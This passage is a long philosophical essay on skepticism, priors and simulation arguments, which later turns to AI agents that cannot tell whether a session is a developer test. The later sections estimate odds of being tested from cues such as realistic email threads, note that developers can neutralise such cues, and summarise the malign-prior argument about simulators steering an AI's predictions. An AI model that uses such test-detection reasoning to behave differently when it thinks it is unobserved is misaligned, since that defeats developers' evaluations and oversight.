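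Neither the real-world hypothesis nor the vat hypothesis predicts anyone's exact experiences, such as seeing a yellow tablecloth. Huemer compares them only on general features of experience, such as the appearance of lasting objects and the absence of glitches. A real world could also be chaotic, so he adds to the real-world hypothesis the claim that there are lasting objects that obey laws. The vat hypothesis needs the same addition, since a brain and a computer are lasting objects. But it still doesn't predict orderly experience, because the agent's experiences would not correspond to those objects.

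### Nine hundred bits gained and lost

The skeptic can make the hypothesis *narrow* by adding that the scientists produce experiences like those of a normal person. It then predicts orderly experience as well as the real-world hypothesis does, but Huemer argues that this addition lowers the hypothesis's prior probability correspondingly.

Suppose the robot's record is 1,000 bits long, and 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records look like views of a stable corridor. If the corridor is real, and probability is spread evenly over those records, each has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The broad hypothesis that software generates the feed spreads probability evenly over all possible records, giving each only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the robot's record looks like the corridor, the likelihood ratio therefore favours the real corridor by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰, or 900 bits.

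Adding the assumption that the software produces an orderly record raises the likelihood to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a gain of 900 bits. But if every record is equally probable, the chance that the software produces an orderly one is 2¹⁰⁰/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. The narrow hypothesis therefore has a prior 900 bits lower than the broad one, which cancels the gain and leaves it exactly as far behind the real-corridor hypothesis as the broad one was.

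The same thing happens with any addition A to a broad hypothesis B. By the laws of probability,

P(E | B) ≥ P(A | B) × P(E | B and A),

so adding A can't raise the likelihood of the evidence E by a larger factor than it lowers the prior. On the narrow reading, then, Huemer rejects step 3 of the skeptic's argument. The hypothesis is so specific that an agent has reason to think it improbable before having any experiences.

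### A copycat hypothesis

In a series of posts about Huemer's textbook *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stronger rival hypothesis, that someone is simulating whatever the best real-world theory describes. This copycat hypothesis doesn't have to list any frames, because all its predictions come from the real-world theory.

Suppose the robot has a list of theories R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on about what a real corridor would be like. For each Rᵢ there is a copy Sᵢ, on which someone simulates a corridor of that kind. The copy makes the same predictions, but its prior is lower by k bits because it also needs a simulator. Adding up over the list gives

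Σ P(Sᵢ) P(E | Sᵢ) = 2⁻ᵏ × Σ P(Rᵢ) P(E | Rᵢ).

The odds of "simulated" to "real" are therefore 2⁻ᵏ to 1 before the robot sees anything, and no observation changes them. With k = 10 they are 1 to 1,024, or about a 0.1 percent credence that the corridor is simulated. If the corridor floods, the real-world theories that allowed for a flood gain credence, and their copies gain it in the same proportion.

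Huemer's point about additions still holds, but the copycat changes what follows from it. Suppose that, if some software is generating the feed, the chance that it perfectly copies an ordinary corridor is 2⁻¹⁰. The broad hypothesis then gives the robot's orderly record a likelihood of at least 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹¹⁰, which is at most 10 bits worse than the real corridor. The figures of 900 and 10 bits are therefore rival estimates of how improbable it is that the robot's inputs would look ordinary if someone were generating them. The 900-bit figure comes from treating all records as equally probable, the calculation Huemer himself likes less. Considering purposes and abilities could easily give 10 bits, for example if there is a 1/16 chance that the simulator's owners want an ordinary corridor, a 1/8 chance that their machine is good enough, and a 1/8 chance that they leave no visible bugs.

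Experience still counts against most generated feeds. Suppose "real" and "generated" start at even odds, and 1/1,024 of the credence in "generated" belongs to the perfect copy. The rest belongs to imperfect software that shows a visible fault on any given morning with probability 1/10. After 50 mornings without a fault, the odds in favour of "real" are about 163 to 1. They rise to about 997 to 1 after 100 mornings and level off at 1,024 to 1 by 200, because by then the robot has eliminated practically every generated feed except the perfect copy.

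### What fixes the cost?

Caplan accepted that the copycat's prior is lower than the real world's, but asked why it should be low in absolute terms, since people in fiction mostly use vats to simulate reality. Huemer replied that writers do this because it makes a good story, and that only a tiny range of motives and abilities would lead scientists to do it. He had also argued that an advanced society would have little reason to simulate ordinary life in a much less advanced one. He thinks that if people's lives were as enjoyable or as beautiful as possible, that would be some evidence for the vat.

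This argument is weaker for a robot, because engineers simulate ordinary corridors to find out how their robots will behave in real ones. For an agent whose inputs are text, the technical obstacles almost disappear as well. A tester can type a convincing email in a minute, and an invented email is as orderly as a genuine one. If half of all testers want an ordinary-looking email and half of those manage to write one without a slip, k is only 2 and the odds are 1 to 4. The value of k should be larger for a robot with several cameras, a microphone and a bumper, because consistent readings from all of them are harder to fake.

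But the robot's beliefs about engineers and testers came through its inputs, so, like the maintenance log, they don't help if everything it has ever received may be fabricated. A prior based on program length would set k without those beliefs, as the length of the extra code for a simulator, but that length depends on the choice of universal machine. A prior that treats all purposes as equally likely depends on how one lists the purposes. Caplan concluded that everything depends on the high prior of the real-world story. He is right about the perfect copy, because no observation affects k.

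A low probability of deception may not be enough to justify the robot's beliefs. Someone who holds one ticket in a large lottery knows that it will very probably lose, yet many philosophers deny that this alone justifies believing that it will lose. Huemer answers that lotteries are special because the ticket holder knows that the same grounds support a false belief about another ticket, the winner. People don't know that anyone is a brain in a vat with the same grounds for a false belief, but a robot may well know something similar about other robots. If it knows that engineers give one robot in a thousand a generated feed, it knows that some other robot has the same grounds for trusting its feed and is wrong. That robot can't use Huemer's answer and would have to argue that high probability is enough for justification.

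### What makes the real world simpler?

Other philosophers have looked for a structural reason to prefer the real-world explanation. Carter's *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism* discusses Bertrand Russell's example of a cat that appears first in one part of a room and then in another. If the cat exists when nobody is looking, it walked across the room and grew hungry in the meantime, which explains why it reappears in a different place and hungrier than before. That explanation isn't available if the cat is only a series of appearances. This is a good argument against the hypothesis that nothing lies behind the appearances, but not against a simulation that keeps track of the cat while it is out of view.

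Jonathan Vogel addressed that kind of simulation in 1990. When someone in it sees a hyacinth by the door, a computer file stands for the hyacinth, and some physical property of the file plays the role of the hyacinth's location. Two real objects cannot be in the same place at the same time, which Vogel considered a necessary truth that needs no further explanation. But two files can contain the same coordinates. The simulation therefore needs an extra rule against it, just as a video game needs code to stop characters walking through walls, and this rule makes the simulation less simple.

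Carter objects that physics, rather than necessity, keeps objects apart. Electrons obey an exclusion principle that scientists discovered by experiment, and some other particles don't obey it. A simulation that calculated the behaviour of every particle would likewise need no separate rule for hyacinths. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, adds that a demon could imagine a space, which would then have whatever properties space necessarily has.

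Laurence BonJour distinguished "analog" from "digital" explanations of experience. In an analog explanation, the features of experience come fairly directly from the features of objects. In a digital one, they come from a representation of such objects, which something then translates into experience. A digital explanation works only if the corresponding analog one would have worked and the translation also succeeds, so it seems to have more ways to fail. BonJour was tentative about this because an all-powerful deceiver couldn't fail at the translation.

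Hasan's own argument applies well to a robot with a camera. As the robot drives past a box, the image of each side stretches or shrinks, and nearby objects cross the view faster than distant ones. Many shapes could produce any one of these images, but very few could produce a long series of them. The laws of perspective explain every frame in the same way, whereas an explanation in terms of a computer with a separate file for each view would need a separate link between each file and its image. But real graphics software applies one projection formula to a three-dimensional model, so it explains the frames in as unified a way as real objects do.

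Hasan argues that a deceiver with a complete model of the world needs an additional intention to give the agent the view from one spot, rather than a view of the distant galaxies or single atoms that the model also contains. The real-world explanation includes nothing that corresponds to this intention, because the position of the agent's sensors explains why it receives that view.

These arguments give reasons to think k is greater than zero, but little indication of its size. One extra rule or intention may add only a few bits. Carter considers the worry that such a small advantage can't justify belief, but doesn't think it decisive. He puts more weight on a dilemma from Ernest Sosa. If the data to be explained include facts about objects and places, the argument assumes the external world it is meant to establish. If they include only the agent's own experiences, they may not be enough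 to support any theory of the world.

A machine is better placed than a person here because its data are a list of numbers, and a program can search for a compact description of the list without assuming that objects exist. The shortest description it finds may use three-dimensional shapes. But the list is useful only if the stored numbers are still the ones the camera recorded, and the memory chip that stores them is itself part of the external world.

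Gifford (2013), in *Skepticism and elegance*, objects that Vogel's approach overlooks the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. A full explanation of experience must include why a square box looks square, and the real-world hypothesis does not explain this merely by positing that the box is square.

Simplicity can also fail to favour the ordinary view. Physicists usually explain why ice melts in coffee and never forms there by supposing that the universe began in an extremely orderly state. On a rival theory, we live in a chance fluctuation of a disordered universe, and much of what we believe about the past is false. Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, argues that in a universe with many copies of us, the usual theory needs an extra assumption about which copies we are likely to be. If the rival theory includes a similar assumption, the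 two are equally simple, and Chen argues that our evidence cannot decide between them.

### Counting layers of simulation

Bradley asks how far simplicity can favor one hypothesis over another when both entail all of the agent's evidence, so that any difference in their probabilities must come from their priors. He orders the hypotheses by their number of layers. At level 1, there is one universe and nobody in it ever runs a realistic simulation. At level 2, someone in the real universe runs a simulation with deceived inhabitants. At level 3, those inhabitants run a simulation of their own, and so on without end. Dreams within dreams and demons who deceive other demons fit the same scheme.

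As with programs of increasing length, the probabilities of the levels must eventually become very small. They could still rise at first and peak at level 7, say, but Bradley thinks the only place for a peak that isn't arbitrary is the beginning. A hypothesis with fewer layers therefore gets a higher prior, and level 1, where an agent can't be in a simulation, gets the highest.

How far ahead level 1 comes depends on how quickly probability falls from one level to the next. If each level has a fixed fraction r of the probability of the one before, level 1 has probability 1 − r.

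| r | Level 1 | Level 2 | All higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

Each row satisfies Bradley's condition. He expects something like the last row, where the simulated levels together are more probable than level 1 and levels 1 and 2 are almost equally probable. He therefore concludes that the argument supports the real world, but only slightly. The condition allows such a slow decline but doesn't require it. If each extra layer adds k bits, then r is 2⁻ᵏ, and the argument shows only that k is above zero.

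Even that modest support may not apply to a modern robot. If its ordinary beliefs are true, engineers build simulated corridors and put robots in them, so the robot already believes that its world has at least two levels. It can't tell from a high prior for level 1 which of those levels it occupies.

Bradley's second argument, the *numerousness argument*, also comes from Huemer's work on simplicity. It starts by giving the levels roughly equal probability, say 1/2 each for levels 1 and 2. If we then ask whether Newton's laws hold, one universe allows two possibilities, each with a probability of 1/4. Two universes allow four, since the laws may hold in both, in neither, only in the first, or only in the second, and each has a probability of 1/8. Any particular one-universe possibility is therefore twice as probable as any particular two-universe possibility. The more details a simulation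 leaves open, the less probable each version of it becomes. But the total probability of level 2 is still 1/2, and a robot that wants to know whether it is being deceived at all needs that total.

Bradley uses both arguments to explain a thought experiment by Hans Reichenbach, in which people live inside a huge cube of white cloth and see shadows of birds on the ceiling. Mirrors outside cast a second set of shadows on one wall, and the two sets move together. The people can reasonably think that one bird causes each pair of shadows. Bradley's arguments support this because one bird is fewer than two and leaves fewer details open. A robot that sees a figure walking and hears footsteps in time with it has the same kind of reason to believe in a single cause, but that cause could be a person or a program that produces both the image and the sound.

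### How much doubt should remain?

These arguments may reduce the credence of skeptical hypotheses without eliminating it. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) suggests a credence of between 0.1 and 1 percent for all radical skeptical scenarios together, give or take a factor of ten. He assigns about 0.1 percent each to the possibilities that he is dreaming, that he is in a small or short-lived simulation, and that he is badly wrong about his place in the cosmos. He reserves a little more for scenarios he has overlooked.

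He asks how anyone could justify a much lower figure. He is fairly sure that dreams are too sketchy to resemble an ordinary afternoon in his office, but experts disagree. If there is a 20 percent chance that he is wrong about dreams in general, and in that case a 20 percent chance that he often dreams of ordinary afternoons, then there is a 4 percent chance that such dreams are common for him. He can't see how that would justify a credence as low as 0.001 percent that he is dreaming now. For simulations, he multiplies the chance that the universe contains many simulated beings by the chance that he is one of them, and then by the chance that his simulation is small or unstable enough to make most of his beliefs false. He expects the product to be small, but sees no reason to think it is extremely small.

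Schwitzgebel assigns a probability of less than 0.0001 percent to the idea that aliens put his brain in a vat last night, because no evidence supports it. He considers it more likely that he is dreaming or in a simulation, because people do dream and computers have improved.

One objection is that this doubt undermines its own support. If Schwitzgebel is in a small simulation, what he has read about computers, which supports the doubt, may be false. He replies with the case of someone whose only evidence about the outside world comes through video feeds. If the feeds show evidence that they are unreliable, the sensible response is to trust them less. It would be odd to dismiss that evidence and trust them fully again. Schwitzgebel accepts that a high credence in one particular scenario may undermine itself, but he thinks a low credence spread over several does not.

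Schwarz would give skeptical scenarios little credence from the start, and simulations a negligible one, because our empirical methods don't work in them. He can't rule out that a café is full of ectoplasmic angels that don't interact with ordinary matter, but he doesn't take the idea seriously, and he views a hidden layer of reality beneath the visible one the same way. He admits that this begs the question against someone who believes in a simulation, but he sees no need to argue with skeptics on their own terms. The comparison with angels is fair when nobody could ever have evidence of the simulator, but less so for a robot that learns, by trusting its empirical methods, that engineers and simulators exist.

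Both base their numbers on judgment. A credence of 0.1 percent corresponds to a k of about 10 bits, and credences from 1 percent down to 0.01 percent correspond to about 7 to 13 bits. Schwitzgebel says he is unconcerned about exact figures, and a difference of a few bits seldom affects what an agent should do.

A small credence in skeptical scenarios can change a decision when the options are close in value. Schwitzgebel describes a Sunday when weeding the garden and reading Borges seemed equally good, with a value of 3 each, but most of the value of weeding lay in the future. He had a 1 percent credence in skeptical scenarios and gave an even chance that any future benefits would vanish in them. That made reading worth 2.995 and weeding 2.980, so he read. A small credence can also matter when the stakes are large. Walking across an empty campus with a credence of about 0.3 percent that he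 was dreaming, he jumped to see whether he could fly, because success would have been delightful and failure would have done almost no harm.

A robot can't just adopt his figures. He gives only a 0.1 percent chance to being in a small simulation because people have little evidence that anyone simulates people. If a robot has good evidence that its makers test most new machines in software first, and has no record of leaving the factory, the same method should give it a much higher number.

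## How probable is it that an agent is simulated?

Schwitzgebel's figure of 0.1 percent for living in a small simulation was a judgment, whereas Nick Bostrom proposed estimating the probability by counting simulated people. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), he argued that ordinary beliefs about computers and the future imply something about how many simulated people there are, and so about how sure anyone can be of not being one. Bostrom starts by granting that the world is roughly as people think it is, then tries to show that this picture gives them a reason to doubt part of it, whereas a skeptic who brings up an evil demon has no evidence for demons.

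### Bostrom's count

A civilisation with enough computing power might simulate its own past in such detail that the simulated people were conscious and had experiences like ours. Bostrom called these *ancestor simulations*, and concluded that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever become able to run them.
2. Almost no civilisations that become able to run them want to.
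3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

The reasoning is arithmetic. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that reach the required stage, i the fraction of those that are interested, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains as many people on average as a real one, there are f × i × N simulated people for each real one, and the simulated fraction is

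fiN / (fiN + 1).

Suppose that 1 percent of civilisations become advanced enough to run simulations of people (f), 1 percent of those are interested in doing so (i), and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations (N). Then fiN is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and 100 out of every 101 people, or about 99 percent, are simulated. If each runs only a thousand simulations, fiN is 0.1 and the fraction falls to about 9 percent. Bostrom thought that an advanced civilisation could run so many simulations that the fraction would be low only if f or i were very close to zero.

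Bostrom used a principle of indifference to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to an agent's credence that it is simulated. If an agent knows that a fraction x of the people with experiences like its own are simulated, and knows nothing else that bears on whether it is one of them, its credence that it is simulated should be x. He thought this version was safe from puzzles like the cube factory because it spreads credence only over observers, not over quantities that one can describe in several ways.

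The argument doesn't establish the third claim, since someone can accept it and believe the first or second claim instead. Bostrom at first gave the third claim a probability of about one in three, and has since declined to name a figure. David Chalmers put the chance that we are simulated above 25 percent.

### Why one calculation stays below one half

In popular discussion the first two claims tend to drop out. Elon Musk, for example, has said that there is a one in a billion chance that we live in base reality, meaning the reality that nobody simulates. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, puts them back. He merges the first two into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs such simulations, and sets it against the hypothesis that somebody does, with a prior of 1/2 for each. Finding oneself alive and thinking doesn't favour either, because Kipping takes both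 to predict it with certainty. If N now stands for the total number of simulated realities on the second hypothesis, the probability of living in the real one is

1/2 + 1 / (2(N + 1)).

Simulated civilisations may run simulations of their own, so Kipping counts by generation. Suppose that the real civilisation, which is the first generation, runs 10 simulations, that half of the simulated civilisations in each generation run 10 more, and that computing power runs out after the fourth generation. There are then 10 + 50 + 250 = 310 simulated realities, and the probability of being in the real one is about 0.502. More simulated realities would bring this probability closer to 0.5 but never below it.

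The even prior produces this result. Kipping and Bostrom agree that if there are 310 simulated realities and one real one, anyone in them is probably simulated. They differ only in how much credence they give to there being no simulated realities. Someone who gives that possibility 10 percent can reach almost 90 percent for being simulated. Someone who splits credence evenly over Bostrom's three claims, instead of Kipping's two hypotheses, gets about a third. The robot had the same trouble when it listed "live" and "generated" as two possibilities and then as four.

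Kipping also assumes that an agent's own existence is no evidence about how many observers there are. Under a rival rule, the *self-indication assumption*, an agent should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in its situation that the hypothesis implies. The weights in the example are then 1 and 311 instead of 1 and 1, and the probability of being real falls to 2/312, or 0.6 percent. The drawback of this rule is that an agent can become nearly certain that the universe contains many observers without looking at it.

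Kipping also considers what we should think if people began to run such simulations. That would refute the hypothesis that nobody does. In the example, 31 civilisations run simulations (the real one, 5 in the second generation and 25 in the third), so the probability of being the real one would drop from about one half to 1/31, or about 3 percent. His argument about the present, when people have run none, is less convincing. He reasons that the real civilisation must run some if anyone does, so a civilisation that has run none cannot be the real one unless nobody ever runs any. But the real civilisation also has a period before its first simulation, and we might be in it.

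### Does the argument undermine its own evidence?

Bostrom's evidence about what computers can do comes from the world around him. If that world is simulated, its computers may not be evidence about the ones that run it. In 2011 he replied that if we are in a simulation, the conclusion is already true, and if we aren't, the evidence is sound and the argument works. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the second half of this reply. He argues that someone who assumes we aren't simulated can't then give any credence to the conclusion that we are.

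Carlsmith sees a deeper problem with the idea that we don't know where we are in our own picture of the world. Suppose the robot maps everything it believes exists. The map includes the robot itself, the corridor, and a door with a crooked scratch near the handle. It also includes the office upstairs, where engineers run nine simulated corridors, none of which has the scratch because nobody recorded it. The robot sees the scratch, so it can place itself in the real corridor on its map. Carlsmith's own example is the books on his shelf, which no descendant is likely to reproduce exactly.

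This seems too easy, and he agrees that it is. He imagines a scientist about to press a button that creates nine simulated people with experiences exactly like hers, each facing what looks like the same button. She should worry that she is already one of the nine. Suppose the machine can't copy the random speckles of light in her visual field, so each simulated person sees different ones. It would be silly for her to point to a speckle and say that she must be real, because nine simulated scientists would be saying the same thing about their own speckles.

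The simulation argument therefore requires her to set aside her beliefs about the speckles while still trusting her beliefs about the number of simulated people. Jonathan Birch objected in 2013 that this is selective skepticism. She needs a reason to doubt the first set of beliefs and keep the second.

Carlsmith's preferred version, which he credits largely to the researcher Katja Grace, answers that question by starting from priors. It compares ten versions of a world with one real history and nine simulated ones. In each version, somebody sees a certain shelf of books in a different one of the ten histories. Before making any observations, an agent has no reason to expect the books in any one history rather than another, so the ten versions deserve the same prior. Seeing the books doesn't favor any version, because somebody sees them in all ten. The agent therefore can't give more than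 10 percent to the version in which it is real. If it gives that version 5 percent, it must give the other nine at least 45 percent between them. The agent can rely on the nine-to-one ratio because all ten versions share it, but it can't use the books to tell which history it is in because it had no prior reason to expect them in any particular one.

This rules out only one combination of beliefs, that there are many simulated people like oneself and that one isn't among them. Suppose someone initially gives 99 percent probability to "nobody runs simulations" and 1 percent to "people will run a million, and we are real". She can keep those two in the ratio 99 to 1 and add a third possibility, that she is one of the million, with a million times the weight of the second. She is then 99.99 percent sure that she is simulated. Teruji Thomas argued for near certainty in roughly this way in 2021.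 But she can instead cut the second possibility to almost nothing, move its 1 percent to being simulated or to something else, and leave the 99 percent unchanged. Carlsmith thinks this second response is more sensible, and it's hard to see why she would have to choose the first. The first response matches the arithmetic of the self-indication assumption, and the second matches that of Kipping's rule.

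Carlsmith remains wary of his own version. Someone has to judge which worlds are similar enough to deserve equal priors, and the cube factory shows how badly such judgments can go. A large enough number of simulations can also outweigh any such judgment. If each simulated version is ten times less probable than the real one but there are a thousand of them, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of being simulated. Even a world where all the evidence indicates that simulations are impossible would be less probable than a world containing enough simulated copies of it, unless the prior for worlds with that many copies shrinks as fast as the number of copies grows. Carlsmith compares this to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger talks someone into handing over a wallet by promising a reward so large that it outweighs every doubt.

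### Agents that people really do copy

Engineers already run artificial agents in simulated surroundings, so such an agent doesn't have to guess whether some future civilisation will want to simulate it. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that an AI could have a fairly complete picture of the world, including the fact that people simulate agents of its kind, and still not know whether it is one of the simulated ones. This is *self-locating uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which of several agents or copies one is. If the AI discovered that it was simulated, it would learn only its own position in a world it already understood, whereas people who made the same discovery would have to revise their whole view of the world and would still wonder who was running the simulation and why.

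Their main example is a game in which this uncertainty changes what agents should do. Two AI agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before they choose, a device shows them a simulation of themselves playing. If the simulated players had no such device, an agent that saw a simulation would know it was real and would defect. So the simulated players get a device too, which shows them a further simulation, and so on. Each time, there is a 1 percent chance that the device won't run another simulation, which stops the process from going on forever.

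An agent can count the simulated games below it but not the levels above. Kovarik and colleagues prove that, regardless of that count, the probability that n levels lie above it is 0.99ⁿ × 0.01. The agent is real if n = 0, so its chance of being real is 1 percent. This matches the average run of the game, which contains 100 rounds, only one of them real. Only the real players' choices earn anything, but the players above can see a simulated player defect and respond by defecting. An agent that is probably simulated therefore has a reason to cooperate, and the game is equivalent to one that the same two players repeat indefinitely.

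Philosophers disagree about how to assign self-locating credences when an agent may go through the same situation several times without remembering it. Kovarik and colleagues avoid most of that dispute. In their setup, at most one pair of players in a run chooses after seeing any given number of simulated games, so most of the competing methods give the same answer.

An AI agent may be unable to tell that it is simulated. A computer runs the agent in the same way whether its surroundings are real or simulated, and everything the agent perceives arrives as a stream of bits, which can be identical in the two cases. One could argue that an agent could always tell, for example because simulated consciousness isn't real consciousness and a conscious agent can tell which it has. Whatever the merits of this argument for people, Kovarik and colleagues don't see how it could apply to AI. They add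 that even if some future conscious AI could always tell, many simpler agents that people test today cannot.

Kovarik and colleagues take more seriously the practical objection that a capable agent might randomly choose an experiment the simulation's designers hadn't prepared for. They reply that this risk depends on how much the agent interacts with the world. Suppose Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs how much to donate to charity, up to $100,000. Cecile can run the programs as often as she likes, and unless her computer has a security flaw, neither program can distinguish the run that moves the money from the others. If the programs had to send the donations from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, she would need convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply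 with the amount of interaction, and leave open how far it can go.

### Ninety-nine tests for every real run

Suppose an AI assistant manages someone's email, and its developers run 99 tests for each real session. The tests are realistic enough that the assistant can't identify them outright, so its prior odds of being in a real session are 1 to 99. It then notices a long thread of dull, half-relevant messages going back four years, which is ten times as probable in a real inbox as in an invented one. The odds become 10 to 99, and the probability that the session is real is 10/109, or about 9 percent.

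A second, independent clue of the same strength brings the odds to 100 to 99, slightly better than even, and a third raises the probability to 91 percent. But if developers find out that the assistant relies on dull threads as a clue, they can add such threads to their tests, which moves the clue's likelihood ratio back towards 1.

To estimate the probability that it is being tested, an agent should use the ratio of tests to real sessions among situations like its own. Suppose an assistant has 99 real sessions for each test, and it comes across a message ordering its own shutdown in one test out of ten but only one real session out of 100,000. When it reads such a message, the odds that the session is real are 99 × 0.00001 to 0.1, or a probability of about 1 percent. An assistant that spends nearly all its time with real users should therefore still suspect a test when something dramatic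 happens.

The developers have records of the sessions they have run, but not of those they will run. They might save the opening of a real session and replay it in a thousand tests next year. The assistant in the original session has exactly the same record as its copies in the replays, so the right ratio of simulated to real sessions depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. The developers can find out the ratio later, but the assistant can't count sessions at all and has to rely on what it is told.

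How far an assistant can rely on a message from its developers about whether a session is real depends on the message. "This session is real" is false in every test that includes it. If developers put it in all real sessions and half of their tests, it doubles the odds that the session is real. If they put it in all their tests too, it leaves the odds unchanged. "Ninety-nine out of a hundred sessions like this one are tests" can be true in every session, so developers can adopt a policy of never lying about the ratio without revealing which sessions are tests. An assistant with good evidence of such a policy has reason to use the figure. Like the robot's maintenance log, though, that evidence is no use if somebody has fabricated the developer as well.

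A 9 percent chance of being real does not make it reasonable to treat the session as a game. If deleting a folder without checking saves the assistant one unit of effort, but does the user 1,000 units of harm when the folder is real, the expected harm is about 90 units.

### Simulators who want something

Some simulators might want to change an agent's beliefs rather than test its behavior. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign" because intelligent beings inside some of its programs would try to steer its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) explains the argument and the objections to it.

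The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight regardless of how long they run, so a very short program that computes a whole universe can have a high weight. Xu's example is the Game of Life, the grid of cells McCarthy used in his thought experiment. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading one cell at intervals might fit into about 16 bytes, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. By comparison, an agent that uses the universal prior for an important decision may have a million bytes of evidence or more.

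Suppose intelligent beings evolve on such a grid and come to understand its physics. They could work out that the cell counts as the output of a short program, and take control of the cell. They could then simulate other universes and look for places where somebody is about to make an important decision using the universal prior. If they set the cell to match the data the decision maker has seen so far, their program predicts those data perfectly and keeps its weight. When the decision comes, they can set the cell to whatever would lead the decision maker to act as they wish.

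Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly and then turns dishonest need not be longer than one that stays honest. The change follows from the beings' plans, which the physics of their universe produces, so nobody has to write it into the program.

The honest program also needs extra bits to find the robot's camera in its universe, which Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, counts by a rule from Hutter. The beings on the grid do much of that searching themselves. They can also ignore every universe in which nobody uses a prior that favours them. Xu guesses that this concentrates their influence by a factor of between a million and a billion, and that ignoring unimportant decisions adds another factor of a thousand. Together these two factors are worth 30 to 40 bits. If the beings' program would otherwise be 20 bits behind the honest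 one, it would end up 10 to 20 bits ahead, with odds of between a thousand and a million to one in its favour. These figures are guesses about hypothetical beings, and they mainly show how few bits it would take to change the outcome.

The regret bound doesn't prevent this, because one confident mistake at the wrong moment may add only ten bits to the robot's total loss.

One objection is that the beings' efforts might cancel out, since different civilisations want different things. Xu replies that one simple universe might dominate for any given decision, or that a hundred rivals could agree to each act with a 1 percent chance. Another objection is that simulating other universes might take more resources than the influence is worth, which Xu treats as an open empirical question. A prior that penalises slow programs would also reduce the beings' weight, although a fast program might still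 find and run a slower one with aims of its own.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, a 2024 post, raises a more basic difficulty. The beings can influence the universal prior, but nobody in a computable universe can compute it, so they can't simulate anyone who really uses it. They could look for people who use a practical substitute, which they can compute. But a practical substitute has to favour programs that run quickly, and the beings' program has to compute an entire universe until life evolves and simulates other universes, so they can't influence the substitute. A commenter replied that manipulation takes less than full simulation: one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win the officials' trust without building a copy of the government. That is a fair point about experts, who share a world with the officials, but it is less clear that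 beings on a grid could make such guesses about the data of a robot in another universe.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) argues that the universal prior can give more weight to a simulation than we should. The writer had doubted this, thinking that if a simulation is likely under the prior, we should take it seriously too. But the prior places the predictor outside the world, so its data could come from anywhere, even the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Under the prior, it is therefore a surprising coincidence that the data come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine, and simulators interested only in decision makers would explain it. We aren't surprised, because we already know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it.

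The post still lists many conditions that the beings' universe would have to meet. It must be simple, produce life fairly early, and contain both a great deal of computing power and beings who care about other universes. The simulators' hypothesis should also lose credence each time an important moment passes and nothing strange happens. The researcher Wei Dai answered that simulators could keep starting new simulations from the latest untouched history, so there would always be many in which the interference is still to come. The post ends with a guess that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, which seems right given how many guesses the argument needs.

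*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) gives an argument that needs neither the universal prior nor beings on a grid. It imagines people on the brink of war with an alien civilisation, who consult an honest, superintelligent oracle. They ask it whether their president, in ten years, will approve of a decision to fight or a decision to give in. By any normal calculation, fighting is the better choice. The oracle reasons that such important moments are rare in reality and easy to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It works out what most simulators would want and concludes that they favour the aliens' values. They would therefore show it a satisfied president if the humans gave in and a dissatisfied one if they fought. So the oracle honestly predicts that giving in is more likely to win approval.

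The trouble arises partly because the oracle may give a higher probability to being simulated than its users do. Simulating the oracle alone takes little computation, and a farmer on the border, whose planet the aliens are about to receive, has far less reason to think that anyone is simulating him. It also arises because the people asked what would probably happen, although the decision matters far more if it is real. Suppose the oracle is 99 percent sure that it is simulated, and that the right choice is worth 1 in a simulation and a million in reality. Giving in, the right choice in a simulation, then has an expected value of 0.99, while fighting, the right choice in reality, has an expected value of 10,000. An oracle that weighed outcomes this way would advise them to fight.

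The same weighing gives the email assistant a reason to check before it deletes a folder, but it doesn't change the assistant's credence. An agent can have excellent reasons to act as if its surroundings are real and equally good reasons to believe that they probably aren't.

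## Could a test from the inside rule out a simulation?

If a robot can't determine by counting whether its surroundings are simulated, it might try an experiment instead. Physicists have proposed experiments to test whether the whole universe is a simulation. How much these experiments can reveal depends on how good the simulation is.

No experiment can change the odds between reality and a perfect simulation, because both would produce the same observations. An imperfect simulation differs from reality somewhere, perhaps because its builders lacked the computing power or patience to copy everything, so some observations would be different in it.

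*Universe creation on a computer* (McCabe, 2018), a reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, argues that simulating a universe on a digital computer does not create that universe, so nobody could be inside even a perfect simulation. This argument doesn't help a robot rule out a simulation, because the robot's program runs on a computer in any case.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.90 that the corridor is real, 0.05 that it is a perfect simulation and 0.05 that it is an imperfect one. The robot runs a test that exposes an imperfect simulation 80 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm, and the test finds nothing.

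| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a clean result | After one clean test | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real corridor | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9474 |
| Perfect simulation | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0521 | 0.0526 |
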